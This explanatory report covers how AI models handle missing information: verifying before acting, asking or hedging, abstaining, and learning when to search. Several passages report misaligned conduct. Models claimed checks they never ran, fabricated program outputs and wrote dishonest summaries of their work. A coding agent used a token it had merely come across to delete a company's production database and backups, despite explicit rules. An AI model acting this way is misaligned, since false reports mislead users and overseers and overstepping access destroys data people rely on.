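Anthropic's reviews of its own models contain some likely examples. In a few cases, Fable 5.1 replaced the address of an internal web page with a nearly identical one that had the wrong ending, as if it had written ".com" for ".net". The model may have followed the usual form of such addresses instead of the one in its context. During training, Opus 5 also reinterpreted problems that appeared to contain typos, without saying so. Correcting a typo is often sensible, but if the apparent typo was intentional, the model has solved a different problem. It should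 mention the discrepancy and say which version it used.

### Claiming a check that never happened

A false claim to have checked can do more damage than a plain guess, because a user who believes it will see no need to check further. In the training episodes that Anthropic reviewed, Opus 5 sometimes made up the contents of files or the output of programs it had not run. In one episode, it had a sample problem to test its program on, but it wrote "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust" in its private reasoning and submitted the program without running it.

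Anthropic has also measured how often a model's final report contradicts what the model did during training. On a shared set of tasks, an automated classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The rates for other recent models were between 0.16% and 0.30%. Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

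In a different test, Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5, according to a guide to the Fable 5 system card (Digital Applied, 2026). That rate for Sonnet 4.6 is about 140 times the earlier one. The most likely reason is that ordinary training tasks rarely involve anything a model might hide, while a test of honest summaries has to create such situations. Newer models did better on both measurements, but neither gives the rate a user should expect.

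An agent's false claim that it checked something is easier to catch than most hallucinations. The software that runs the agent can record every file it opens and every command it runs. If the agent says it read the configuration file and the record doesn't show that step, the claim is false. A user without access to the record can ask for the exact line that supports the answer and look for it in the file.

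### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on, along with the backups. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took a single request to Railway, which hosted the data.

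According to the AI Incident Database, the agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of a system where developers can test changes without affecting customers. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the agent found mismatched login details and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It assumed the deletion would affect only staging, but the volume held production data and the recent backups.

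The agent's decision to delete the volume depended on the claim that it belonged only to staging. The agent could have checked this first by looking at what the volume contained and which environments used it. Crane adds that Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Since the deletion looked irreversible, even a small doubt would have justified several minutes of reading.

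The agent's access permissions made its bad assumption disastrous. It used a token, a kind of password for software, that it had come across during its work, and PocketOS hadn't realized that the token allowed such deletions. With a more limited token, the same assumption would probably have produced an error message. Railway's system also carried out the request at once, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the deletion wiped the backups along with the database.

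The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Tom's Hardware reported the same week that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway also broadened a policy that delays deletions by 48 hours, which protects customers whether or not an agent reads the documentation.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, its reply included the words "I guessed instead of verifying". The Verge advised readers to be skeptical of details that came from the chatbot. A model writes such a reply afterward, using the text of the conversation and its knowledge of how people apologize. It has no record of the computation that produced the earlier decision. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but its internal activity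 showed a different method.

Only one of the reply's two claims can be checked. A record of the agent's commands would show whether it looked at the volume or opened Railway's documentation before the deletion, but not whether it weighed the risk and guessed or never considered that the volume might hold production data. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because a rule against guessing may work on an agent that knows it is guessing, but one that sees nothing to doubt has no reason to apply it.

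### Telling a model to read first

Developers often instruct a model to read files before answering. *Official Claude Prompting*, by prosperinai, reprints a sample instruction from Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.5, which sometimes proposed changes to code without reading it. The sample includes "Do not speculate about code you have not inspected" and requires the model to open any file the user mentions before explaining it. This is a better instruction than "be careful" because it names a specific action, so a developer can check whether the model did it.

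Models don't always follow such instructions. PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in its project's settings, according to Crane, and the agent deleted the database anyway. Newer models may also need fewer instructions. In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reported that the company had removed over 80% of the system prompt in its coding tool, Claude Code, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable drop in their scores on its coding evaluations. But those evaluations mostly reward working code, so they could miss an increase in unchecked explanations. A developer who wants to drop the instruction to read first should test separately for such explanations.

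The layout of the prompt can help with long documents too. For inputs of more than about 20,000 tokens, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends putting the documents at the top and the question at the end. It also suggests asking the model to quote the relevant passages before it answers, which gives the model the exact wording to work from and lets the user check the quotes against the original.

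### When reading everything is a mistake

A model may have too many files to read them all. Suppose a software project has 2,000 files that average 1,500 tokens each. Reading them all would take 3 million tokens, which is more than most models can hold in context at once. At $1 per million tokens, it would also cost $3 for every question, while reading only the six lines of `validate_order` would cost a small fraction of a cent.

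Too much text can make the answer worse as well as slower. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, the context fills up fast, and the model's performance declines as it does. The extra files may also contain something that looks relevant but isn't. The online shop might have kept, in an archive folder, an old version of `validate_order` that did only check the order. An assistant that had read the whole project could describe that version instead of the current one, and even quote it correctly.

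In a large project, the assistant usually does better to search for the function's name, open the version the program uses, and then follow only the links that could change the answer. It can still miss something, such as a setting in another file that switches the function off. If an error would be serious, the assistant can run the function on a test order and check whether the stock changes.

A model should read all of a ten-page contract instead of searching it. Reading it takes seconds, and a model that searches for "days" might stop too early. For example, page 3 of an option agreement may give departing employees 30 days to buy their shares, while a schedule on page 9 gives a year to anyone the company has made redundant.

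## When should a model ask, hedge or say it does not know?

Some facts are neither on the web nor in the user's files. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) gives the example "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned, so the model should ask.

If a question has two possible meanings, the model can give both answers when they are short. Asked for the capital of Georgia, it can say that it is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state, which takes no longer than asking which one the user meant. It should ask first if the answers would be long, as with a week's travel plan. If a fact is public but the model has no search tool, it can give what it remembers and say how old that information is, or decline if it is less sure than the stakes require. If nobody knows the answer,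 the model should say so and offer whatever evidence there is.

### A rule for asking

A model should ask the user for a fact when the user probably knows it and the plausible answers would lead to different advice. Otherwise, it should state its assumption and proceed.

When a dose depends on a dog's weight, it is safer for the model to ask for the weight, with its unit, than to assume one or give the owner a formula. At 5 mg/kg, a 4 kg terrier needs 20 mg and a 30 kg Labrador needs 150 mg. If the model assumed a medium-sized dog of 15 kg, its answer of 75 mg would be almost four times the terrier's dose and half the Labrador's. If it told the owner to multiply the weight by five, an owner who thinks of the Labrador as 66 pounds would get 330 mg.

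The prescription is doubtful too, because vets seldom prescribe much more than 2 mg/kg a day. The owner may have misread the label on a bottle of 5 mg tablets, so the model should also ask what the label says before it works out any dose.

Now suppose the owner asks whether to give the tablets with food. The model still doesn't know the dog's weight, but the answer is yes for both a terrier and a Labrador, so it should say so. If the owner asks whether to stop the tablets because the dog seems better, the answer depends on how long the dog has been taking them, since stopping suddenly after several weeks can be dangerous. The model can say it assumes the dog has taken them for more than a few days, and advise the owner to call the vet before stopping. If the assumption is wrong, the owner has made an unnecessary phone call.

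The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) tested a prompt with almost the same rule. The prompt tells a model to ask focused questions when missing information could materially change the answer, and to give guidance based on stated assumptions where possible. All four models that used it scored higher on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. The prompt also tells models to check the request for false premises, so better questions may explain only part of the gain.

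### Guessing before the details arrive

People often leave details out of their first message and add them later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how 15 models handle this, using 600 tasks that included programming and school mathematics. They split each task into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message.

In one task, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it receives the melting rate will give 3 hours. The right answer is 5 hours, because he gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

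Scores fell by an average of 39% when the models got the details gradually. When they got the same details in a single list, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so the way the tasks were split wasn't the main cause of the drop.

Models did worst when they answered early. On the programming and mathematics tasks, they averaged 30.9 out of 100 when they first gave a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Early guessers scored lower even though they had more attempts, since a conversation stopped early only if the model got the answer right. But the researchers didn't make any model wait, so some of the difference may come from which tasks the models chose to guess early on.

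Laban and Hayashi think that models rely too heavily on their own earlier answers. One sign of this is that even correct programs were 27% longer when the model received the details gradually, as if they still contained leftovers from earlier attempts. Another is that GPT-4o did worse even when the user repeated every detail in a final message. On four of the tasks, this repetition raised its average from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 93.0 when it had the whole task from the start. The final message left nothing out, so the earlier conversation was probably still lowering its score.

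Asking a good question helps only if the model uses the reply. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes models that acknowledge a clarification but still give an answer influenced by the interpretation it ruled out.

Newer models do slightly better. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training can largely close the gap, based on experiments with five models.

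Laban and Hayashi's tasks usually lacked several details that changed the answer. In that situation, a model should hold back its full answer. If only one such detail is missing, the model can still answer early by stating an assumption, which the user can easily correct. Once a conversation has gone wrong, the researchers recommend having the model summarize all the requests so far and starting a new chat with that summary.

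### Do models ask for the right fact?

Models usually detect that facts are missing but underestimate how many. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, built puzzles in which they could count the facts a model needed. Suppose a model has to identify a swimming animal that is either a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. It may need to ask whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. If the animal has gills, it must be the shark, so one question is enough, but identifying the penguin takes all three.

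The study tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the logic puzzles, models judged that nothing was missing only 0.6% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. When they had to name the smallest set of facts that would settle a puzzle, no model got more than 40% right with two facts missing, or 20% with three. Telling them how many facts they needed helped only modestly. Models could solve the same puzzles when given the facts, so the difficulty was in choosing what to ask.

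A poor first question did little harm if the model kept asking questions, and stopping too early was a bigger problem. For 12 of 14 models, conversations where only the second question was useful ended with enough information almost as often (within 5 percentage points) as those that began with a useful question.

The order of the questions mattered in medical cases. With pelvic pain, for example, a doctor needs to know whether the pain is acute or chronic before choosing an examination. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate, even when they eventually got every fact they needed.

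*PSEBench* (2026) tests whether models ask for a missing fact when they sort reports of patient-safety incidents. On 1,362 cases with a missing fact, the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 families asked roughly one question per case. Several other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-nano, often didn't ask. The three specialist medical models almost never did, so medical training evidently doesn't teach a model to ask. Llama 3.1 8B asked at least four questions in most cases but rarely asked about the missing fact.

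Real medical conversations are harder to grade because people can disagree about which questions were necessary. To deal with this, OpenAI's HealthBench grades each conversation against criteria that physicians wrote for it. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, the benchmark has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, divided among seven themes. One theme is context-seeking, or asking for missing information that the answer needs. The overall score combines all seven themes, so a model can score well overall even if it does poorly on context-seeking.

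*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) goes further by separating essential questions from those that are merely useful. A model can't make up for missing an essential question by asking several useful ones. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) deletes the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and checks whether the model notices. The method takes little work, but it sometimes removes the user's actual request rather than a medical detail.

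A short instruction can make models ask sooner. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), 9 of 12 first replies gave advice before asking for details. With an instruction that added no medical facts about the case, none did. But asking sooner doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis, because the instruction may not improve what the model asks or how it uses the reply. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) and *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) both cite an earlier test, MediQ, in which telling models to ask follow-up questions made them perform worse.

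### Reasoning training can make models less willing to abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues found that models that think longer notice less often that a question has no definite answer. They tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, some about things nobody knows and others with a false premise or a missing detail.

In a test of reasoning training, two reasoning models abstained correctly 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They did worse even on mathematics, the subject they had trained on most. Some of the mathematics problems were unanswerable because everything before the final question had been deleted, and the models often invented the missing information. When one of the reasoning models was allowed to reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse.

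The models' reasoning often included doubt, but they still gave a definite answer, as Claude Opus 5 did with the cube puzzle. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but don't report it.

A likely cause is that this training rewards correct final answers and uses only problems that have one. Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the open models after each stage of training, so the stages can be compared. Abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check, which supports this explanation. But on questions with a missing detail, abstention had already dropped sharply in an earlier stage, when the model learned to imitate sample answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that few of those samples answered questions with a missing detail.

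The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both from 2025 or earlier, so it may not apply to current ones. The grader was a small model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Still, the finding is a good reason to test abstention separately whenever a developer improves a model's reasoning. Using a larger model barely helped, but a system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model, with little increase in needless abstention.

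### What a useful statement of uncertainty contains

A useful statement of uncertainty identifies the doubtful claim, gives the reason for the doubt, dates the information if it can change, and explains how to check it. A blanket disclaimer does none of this:

| Blanket disclaimer | More useful statement |
|---|---|
| "I may be wrong. Please consult a professional." | "You probably have 90 days after you leave to exercise your options. That is the usual period, but I haven't seen your agreement. Look for the section on leaving the company." |
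| "My information may be out of date." | "The museum closed at 6 p.m. as of April 2026, when my training data ends. Check its website before you go, because the hours may have changed." |
| "As an AI, I can't predict the future." | "Nobody knows what the shares will sell for in three years. You can ask the company for its latest valuation, but that only covers what they are worth now." |

The disclaimers could go under any answer, right or wrong, so they don't help anyone tell which answers to check. The statement about the museum would be wrong if the model had just looked up the answer.

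The reason a model gives for asking or hedging also has to be true. A model can see from its context that it has received no agreement. But if it says that sources disagree when it hasn't looked at any, it adds a second unsupported claim. Saying "I'm 70% sure" is useful only if the model's confidence is well calibrated.

### How people respond to confident answers

People tend to trust models too much when nothing in the answer signals doubt. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in them. When people read the models' standard explanations, their confidence was much less well calibrated than the models' own. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. The models were overconfident on those questions too, so passing on their confidence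 wouldn't have removed the whole error. But rewording the explanations to reflect each model's confidence narrowed the calibration gap between people and models, which suggests that better wording helps.

Fluent writing can make up for wrong facts in users' ratings of a chatbot. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarizes an experiment in which users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that was right. Accuracy may still have mattered to them, since the eloquent chatbot's style could have offset a penalty for its errors.

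A friendly manner has a similar effect. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports on a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The researchers think giving users a way to verify answers may restore some scepticism.

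Many dog owners won't act on a note that says "check the label". In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that some users always checked a chatbot's answers and others never did, even with fact-checking tools available. Warmth also made people more likely to agree with wrong answers. If the model can do the check itself, it shouldn't leave it to the user.

### When questions and hedges get in the way

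Users have good reason to complain about assistants that question them at length or hedge everything, because sometimes the model already has the answer. Huang and colleagues note that a mid-sized model got 60% to 70% of the MediQ cases right from the incomplete first description, without asking any questions. *AbstentionBench* also includes MediQ, and the models it tested almost never abstained on those cases. The benchmark scores this as a serious failure, but a model that always abstained would have withheld many correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5 did withhold some correct answers until it was instructed to give a best guess.

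An error rate of 30% to 40% is still far too high for a diagnosis that somebody will act on. The MediQ result supports giving a provisional answer along with the question more than it supports skipping the question.

Questions also take users' time. Suppose a question takes 15 seconds to answer and changes the advice for one user in 50. Asking everybody then takes 12.5 minutes of users' time for each answer it improves. That is worth it to prevent an overdose, but not to improve a film recommendation.

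It also matters whether a model asks its questions together or one at a time. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, marks down those that consistently ask several questions at once when they should ask one at a time. Huang and colleagues found that, with the same total number of questions, models often got more of the facts they needed by spreading the questions over several turns, since each reply can guide the next question. But if someone wants to book a restaurant table, the model can ask for the date and the number of people together, because neither answer affects the other question.

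Too many hedges can also hide the one that matters. If the assistant sounds as doubtful about giving prednisone with food as it does about the 5 mg/kg dose, the owner can't tell that the dose is the part to check.

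## Can models be trained to search at the right times?

Training can make a model skip many needless searches, usually with a small loss of accuracy. It probably influences how often a model searches more than instructions do, since OpenAI's models still searched at very different rates when researchers gave them the same system prompt. Training a model to predict whether a search will help is harder.

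Researchers have tried three approaches. A separate router can decide whether to search before the model answers, the model's uncertainty can trigger a search, or the model can learn to decide for itself.

### An outside router

A router reads each question and decides whether the main model should search. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KBM*, built one as follows:

1. The main model answers each training question 30 times without searching.
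2. If more than 90% of the answers are right, the team labels the question "known". Otherwise it is "unknown". A model that gets 20 of 30 right is at 67%, so that question is unknown.
3. A second model learns to predict these labels from the question alone.
4. In use, the main model answers "known" questions from memory. For the others, the software searches Google and adds the top ten results to the context.

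The threshold is high because a search adds little when the model is nearly always right, and a bad page could make the answer worse. If nobody has the right answers, the team can instead label questions by how closely the 30 answers agree.

On 11 sets of questions in English and Chinese, the main model averaged 53.4% without search and 79.2% when it always searched. When the router chose which questions to search for, the model searched for 67.5% of them and scored 78.8%. When the same number of questions was chosen at random, it scored 74.7%, about four points lower.

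### Uncertainty as a trigger

The second approach decides when to search without a router. In FLARE, the software monitors the probability of each piece of text as the model writes its answer. When a probability falls below a threshold, the software searches and has the model rewrite the passage. SeaKR, from Yao and colleagues, and the probe in When2Tool use the model's internal states instead of these probabilities.

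*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared eight published methods with 27 simple measures of uncertainty, such as how much several answers to the same question differ. All of them used Llama 3.1 8B and Wikipedia. The table shows the share of responses that contained the correct answer. The last two columns show the result of whichever method in each group did best on each test, so they overstate how well both groups perform.

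| Test | Never search | Always search | Best simple measure | Best published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 49.6% |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% | 29.8% |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 66.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 45.6% |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 43.8% |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 14.0% |

The questions in the first three tests mostly need one fact each, and on those tests the simple measures did about as well as the published methods or better. The five simple measures that the team studied most closely averaged at most two calls to the model per question, while one published method averaged 80 on MuSiQue.

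The team calls the two groups comparable on the other three tests, whose questions require combining several facts, but the seven-point gap on one of them, 2WikiMultiHopQA, is large. Better timing probably doesn't explain the gap, because DRAGIN, the best method on that test, was no better than chance at predicting which questions the model could answer from memory. It searched about three times per question, so it had more chances to find each fact.

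With the simple measures, the model seldom skipped a search, except on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The benefit of skipping was clearest on TriviaQA, where the model did worse when it always searched than when it never did. With one simple measure, it scored 65.0% while searching for only 22% of the questions.

### Stated confidence as a trigger

Developers who use a commercial model usually can't see its internal states, but they can ask it how confident it is. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) tested this on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 with 3,000 questions. Each model gave a provisional answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence was below a threshold, the software retrieved up to five passages and the model answered again.

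| Method | Average score (word overlap with the right answer) | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Retrieve when confidence is low | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |

The method retrieved 20% fewer passages but used 28% more tokens, because every question needed a provisional answer first. Stated confidence predicted which questions would benefit from retrieval with an AUROC of only 0.63.

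Even the small gain in score may not come from better decisions. On one of the six tests, GPT-5.5 never reported full confidence, so the method retrieved passages for every question, as "always retrieve" does. It still scored 0.015 higher, nearly as much as the average gain of 0.016. Chance or a difference in the set-up must explain that result, and could explain much of the gain on the other tests. After correction for the number of comparisons, the method was significantly better than always retrieving in two of 18 cases and significantly worse in one.

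### How much good timing can gain

Retrieval can correct a wrong answer or make a right one wrong. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) prove in *Know Before You Fetch* that the rates of these two outcomes limit how much any rule for deciding when to retrieve can gain. Suppose a model is right 54% of the time from memory, and retrieval corrects 15% of all answers and makes 13% wrong. Always retrieving gives 56% accuracy. A perfect rule would keep every correction and avoid every new error, which gives 69%. This is 13 points better than always retrieving, the better of the two fixed policies, and the gain equals the smaller of the two rates.

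Those figures are close to the team's results for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with passages from a large Wikipedia index. A rule based on the model's confidence gained about five of the possible 13 points. When each question came with a small set of passages that usually contained the answer, retrieval spoiled only 3.7% of answers, and the rule gained about one point at most. Better timing therefore adds little accuracy when the search tool is very good, though skipping searches may still save money.

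The rule may not save time, because the model has to answer from memory before the rule can be applied. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, answering from memory took 107 milliseconds, while retrieving one passage and answering from it took 132. To be faster than always retrieving one passage, the rule would have to skip retrieval for about 80% of the questions.

### Teaching the model to decide

Early systems used examples to teach models to request searches. Self-RAG, from 2023, trained a model to write markers to request a search and judge the passages it returned. Adapt-LLM trained a model to write a marker when it didn't know the answer. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Self-RAG model searched for 29.7% of the questions and scored 44.6% on average. When the same number of questions was chosen at random for searching, it scored 45.6%, so its timing was no better than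 chance. That model is built on Llama 2, which is now very old.

Most recent work uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times with a search tool available, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. In Search-R1, a widely used version from 2025, an attempt earns 1 point if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

Rewarding a model only for right answers teaches it to search, because searching often produces them. But a right answer earns the same reward with or without a search, so the model has no reason to skip searches it doesn't need. *ADASEARCH* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model searched for every question in seven tests, although it could have answered 27.6% of the questions from memory.

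An obvious remedy is to subtract a cost for each search. Suppose a model gets equal numbers of three kinds of question, and can search at most once. These figures are invented:

| Kind of question | Right from memory | Right after a search | Gain from searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 97% | 0.02 |
| Half-remembered | 60% | 80% | 0.20 |
| Unknown | 10% | 70% | 0.60 |

The model earns most by searching only when the gain exceeds the cost:

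| Cost per search | Questions it searches for | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 82% |
| 0.05 | Half-remembered and unknown | 82% |
| 0.30 | Unknown only | 75% |
| 0.70 | None | 55% |

A search penalty of 0.05 removes a third of the searches and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. At a search penalty of 0.70, the model guesses on every question, including the unknown questions, which it gets wrong nine times out of ten. Guessing doesn't lower its score, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing on an unknown question would lose 0.8 points on average, so at this search penalty the model would score higher by saying "I don't know".

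Penalizing searches during training can make a model less accurate. When Lin and colleagues subtracted 0.05 per search from the reward for a right answer, the accuracy of a small Qwen model fell from 38.1% to 33.2%. The model often skipped searches that it needed.

One possible reason is that the training algorithm compares the rewards for different attempts at the same question and rescales the differences. If two attempts get a reward of 1 and two get 0.95, it favours the first pair as strongly as if the others had got 0. A small penalty for searching can therefore strongly discourage searching on questions the model always gets right, and the model may then also search less on questions where it needs to.

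### AdaSearch: deciding first, then answering

AdaSearch, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, avoids a cost per search by training the decision separately:

1. The model practises answering questions both from memory and with search, and earns a point for each right answer.
2. It then answers each training question several times from memory. If at least half the answers are right, the label is "yes, it can answer this". Otherwise the label is "no".
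3. The model practises predicting the label. It writes out its reasoning, then "yes" or "no", and earns a point if it matches.
4. In use, the model makes this decision first. Depending on the result, the software then tells it to answer from memory or lets it search.

The team tested two models with about 3 billion parameters each and gave each an awareness score from 0 to 100. A model scores high if it answers from memory most of the questions it can answer that way, but few others. A model that always searches scores 0.

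| Training method | Qwen2.5: right answers | Qwen2.5: awareness | Llama 3.2: right answers | Llama 3.2: awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 38.1% | 0.1 | 40.7% | 2.1 |
| The same, minus 0.05 per search | 33.2% | 47.3 | 36.2% | 53.4 |
| The same, plus a bonus for matching labels made before training | 34.1% | 51.3 | 36.6% | 55.8 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 54.0 | 39.0% | 60.6 |

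AdaSearch made 34% to 38% fewer searches than the model rewarded only for right answers, but its accuracy was about two points lower. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a search costs, and two points is a lot to lose if searches are nearly free.

The team suspects that the labels in the third row went out of date because the model's recall improved during training. AdaSearch makes its labels after that improvement. But up-to-date labels can't be the whole explanation, because a version that continuously updated its labels and trained both skills together did worse than AdaSearch.

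The model's written reasoning gives users an explanation for why it skipped a search, but that explanation may not be the real cause. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it did arithmetic didn't match its internal activity.

### Rewarding confident searches

A model may also search several times while it works through one question. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined each step separately and found that Search-R1 searched both too much and too little. It didn't need 27.7% of its searches, and it was wrong in 34% of the steps it took without searching.

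The β-GRPO method gives a point only if the final answer is right and the model was confident in its search queries. It measures confidence by the lowest probability the model gave to any piece of text in a query, which has to exceed 0.4. For example, a right answer earns nothing if one word of the query had a probability of 0.3.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 34.4% on seven tests, compared with 30.9% for the same model trained with the ordinary reward. Errors in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%. The share of needless searches fell only slightly, from 21.1% to 19.9%. That small change makes sense because the extra condition concerns the model's confidence in its query, which is a poor indicator of whether it could have answered without searching. The method also failed when the team trained a model from scratch, so they had to start with one that could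 already search.

### MetaRAG: matching the action to the belief

*MetaRAG* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model by rewarding it for acting on its own estimate of whether it can answer. At each step, the software randomly proposes searching or answering, and the model assesses the proposal before choosing either action. The software also prompts the model separately on whether it can answer confidently, and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

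A step counts as consistent if the model answers when "Yes" is more likely, or searches when "No" is. The reward is:

reward = (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) × (1 + 0.1 × share of consistent steps)

An attempt with a right answer and two consistent steps out of three earns about 1.07, and an attempt with a wrong answer earns 0 regardless of consistency. When the team also gave credit for consistency on wrong answers, accuracy fell from 41.7% to 39.6%, and the model searched less.

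A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters answered 41.7% of questions correctly, with 1.60 searches per question. Search-R1 got 33.6% right with 2.45 searches, and GiGPO, the strongest competing method, got 39.8% with 1.32.

The higher accuracy, however, came from the rest of the method, including the habit of considering a proposed action first, and not from the consistency bonus. Without the bonus, the model got 41.9% right but made 2.14 searches per question, so the bonus cut searches by a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy. Rewarding the model only for avoiding needless searches cut them to 1.33 per question and lowered accuracy slightly, while rewarding it only for avoiding premature answers raised accuracy to 42.4%, with 2.56 searches.

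Acting on uncertainty helps a model only as far as that uncertainty is accurate, and MetaRAG improved its accuracy very little. In a larger version, the AUROC for how well uncertainty separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't was 0.595 before training and 0.602 after. The rival methods all lowered this score, so preserving it is still an achievement.

### Comparing outcomes with and without search

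AdaSearch's labels record whether a model can answer from memory, not whether a search would help. A question that the model fails with or without a search therefore gets the label "no", and the model learns to search for it.

*When Should LLMs Search?* (Kim, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, has a model answer each question twice, once without search and once with a forced search. A judge marks both answers, and the results determine the question's label. If the model succeeds without search, the label is "no search". If it succeeds only with search, the label is "search". If it fails both times, the label is "unsolved", and the main score excludes the question.

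This comparison also works for ambiguous questions. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, a model that doesn't search may rightly ask which Georgia they mean, while the same model with search may answer "Tbilisi" without asking. The label is then "no search", even though the model didn't know which place the user meant.

Kim trained two small models on these labels and scored their decisions from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to the two kinds of question. Google's Gemma E2B improved from 0.71 to 0.82, mainly because it made fewer needless searches. Qwen3.5-4B improved from 0.71 to 0.84 and also missed fewer of the searches it needed. The same training therefore corrected different faults in the two models, which a fixed penalty per search would be unlikely to do.

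Labels based on one attempt with search and one without depend heavily on chance. If a model is right half the time with or without search, it will fail without search and succeed with it on a quarter of such questions, and these questions will wrongly get the label "search". Repeating both attempts would reduce this problem but multiply the computation needed.

### Does the training carry over?

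Most of these experiments used small open models and short factual questions with a known answer. Some results carry over to new questions. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues set a trigger on one test and used it on another, accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, though the trigger became worse at detecting what the model knew. MetaRAG also helped a 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.9 points higher than with GiGPO.

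A confidence threshold may not carry over to another model. Sah and colleagues had both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash retrieve unless the model reported full confidence. GPT-5.5 retrieved for 98.5% of the questions and Gemini for 62.8%.

The tests of AdaSearch and MetaRAG also don't measure whether a model has learned to look up current events, the most obvious reason to search. Both used a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, years older than the models, so a search could hardly ever return news that was missing from a model's training data.

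Labels go out of date when the world changes as well as when the model does. In 2025, a good model would have named Nicolás Maduro as Venezuela's president 30 times out of 30, so the question would have received the label "known". A router that had learned this label could have skipped the search on 3 January 2026. However, routers can learn to search more often when answers change quickly. Zhang and colleagues' router searched on 94.6% of FreshQA's fast-changing questions and 75.9% of its never-changing ones.

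A better search tool can also make old labels wrong, because a search that used to fail may now succeed. The survey *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists unfamiliar search tools as an open problem, along with predicting whether a search will be useful.

Larger models can learn good timing in clear cases. The commercial models GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, for example, searched for most questions about recent news and almost none about well-known facts. Their developers haven't published enough about the training to show which of these methods, if any, produced that behaviour.

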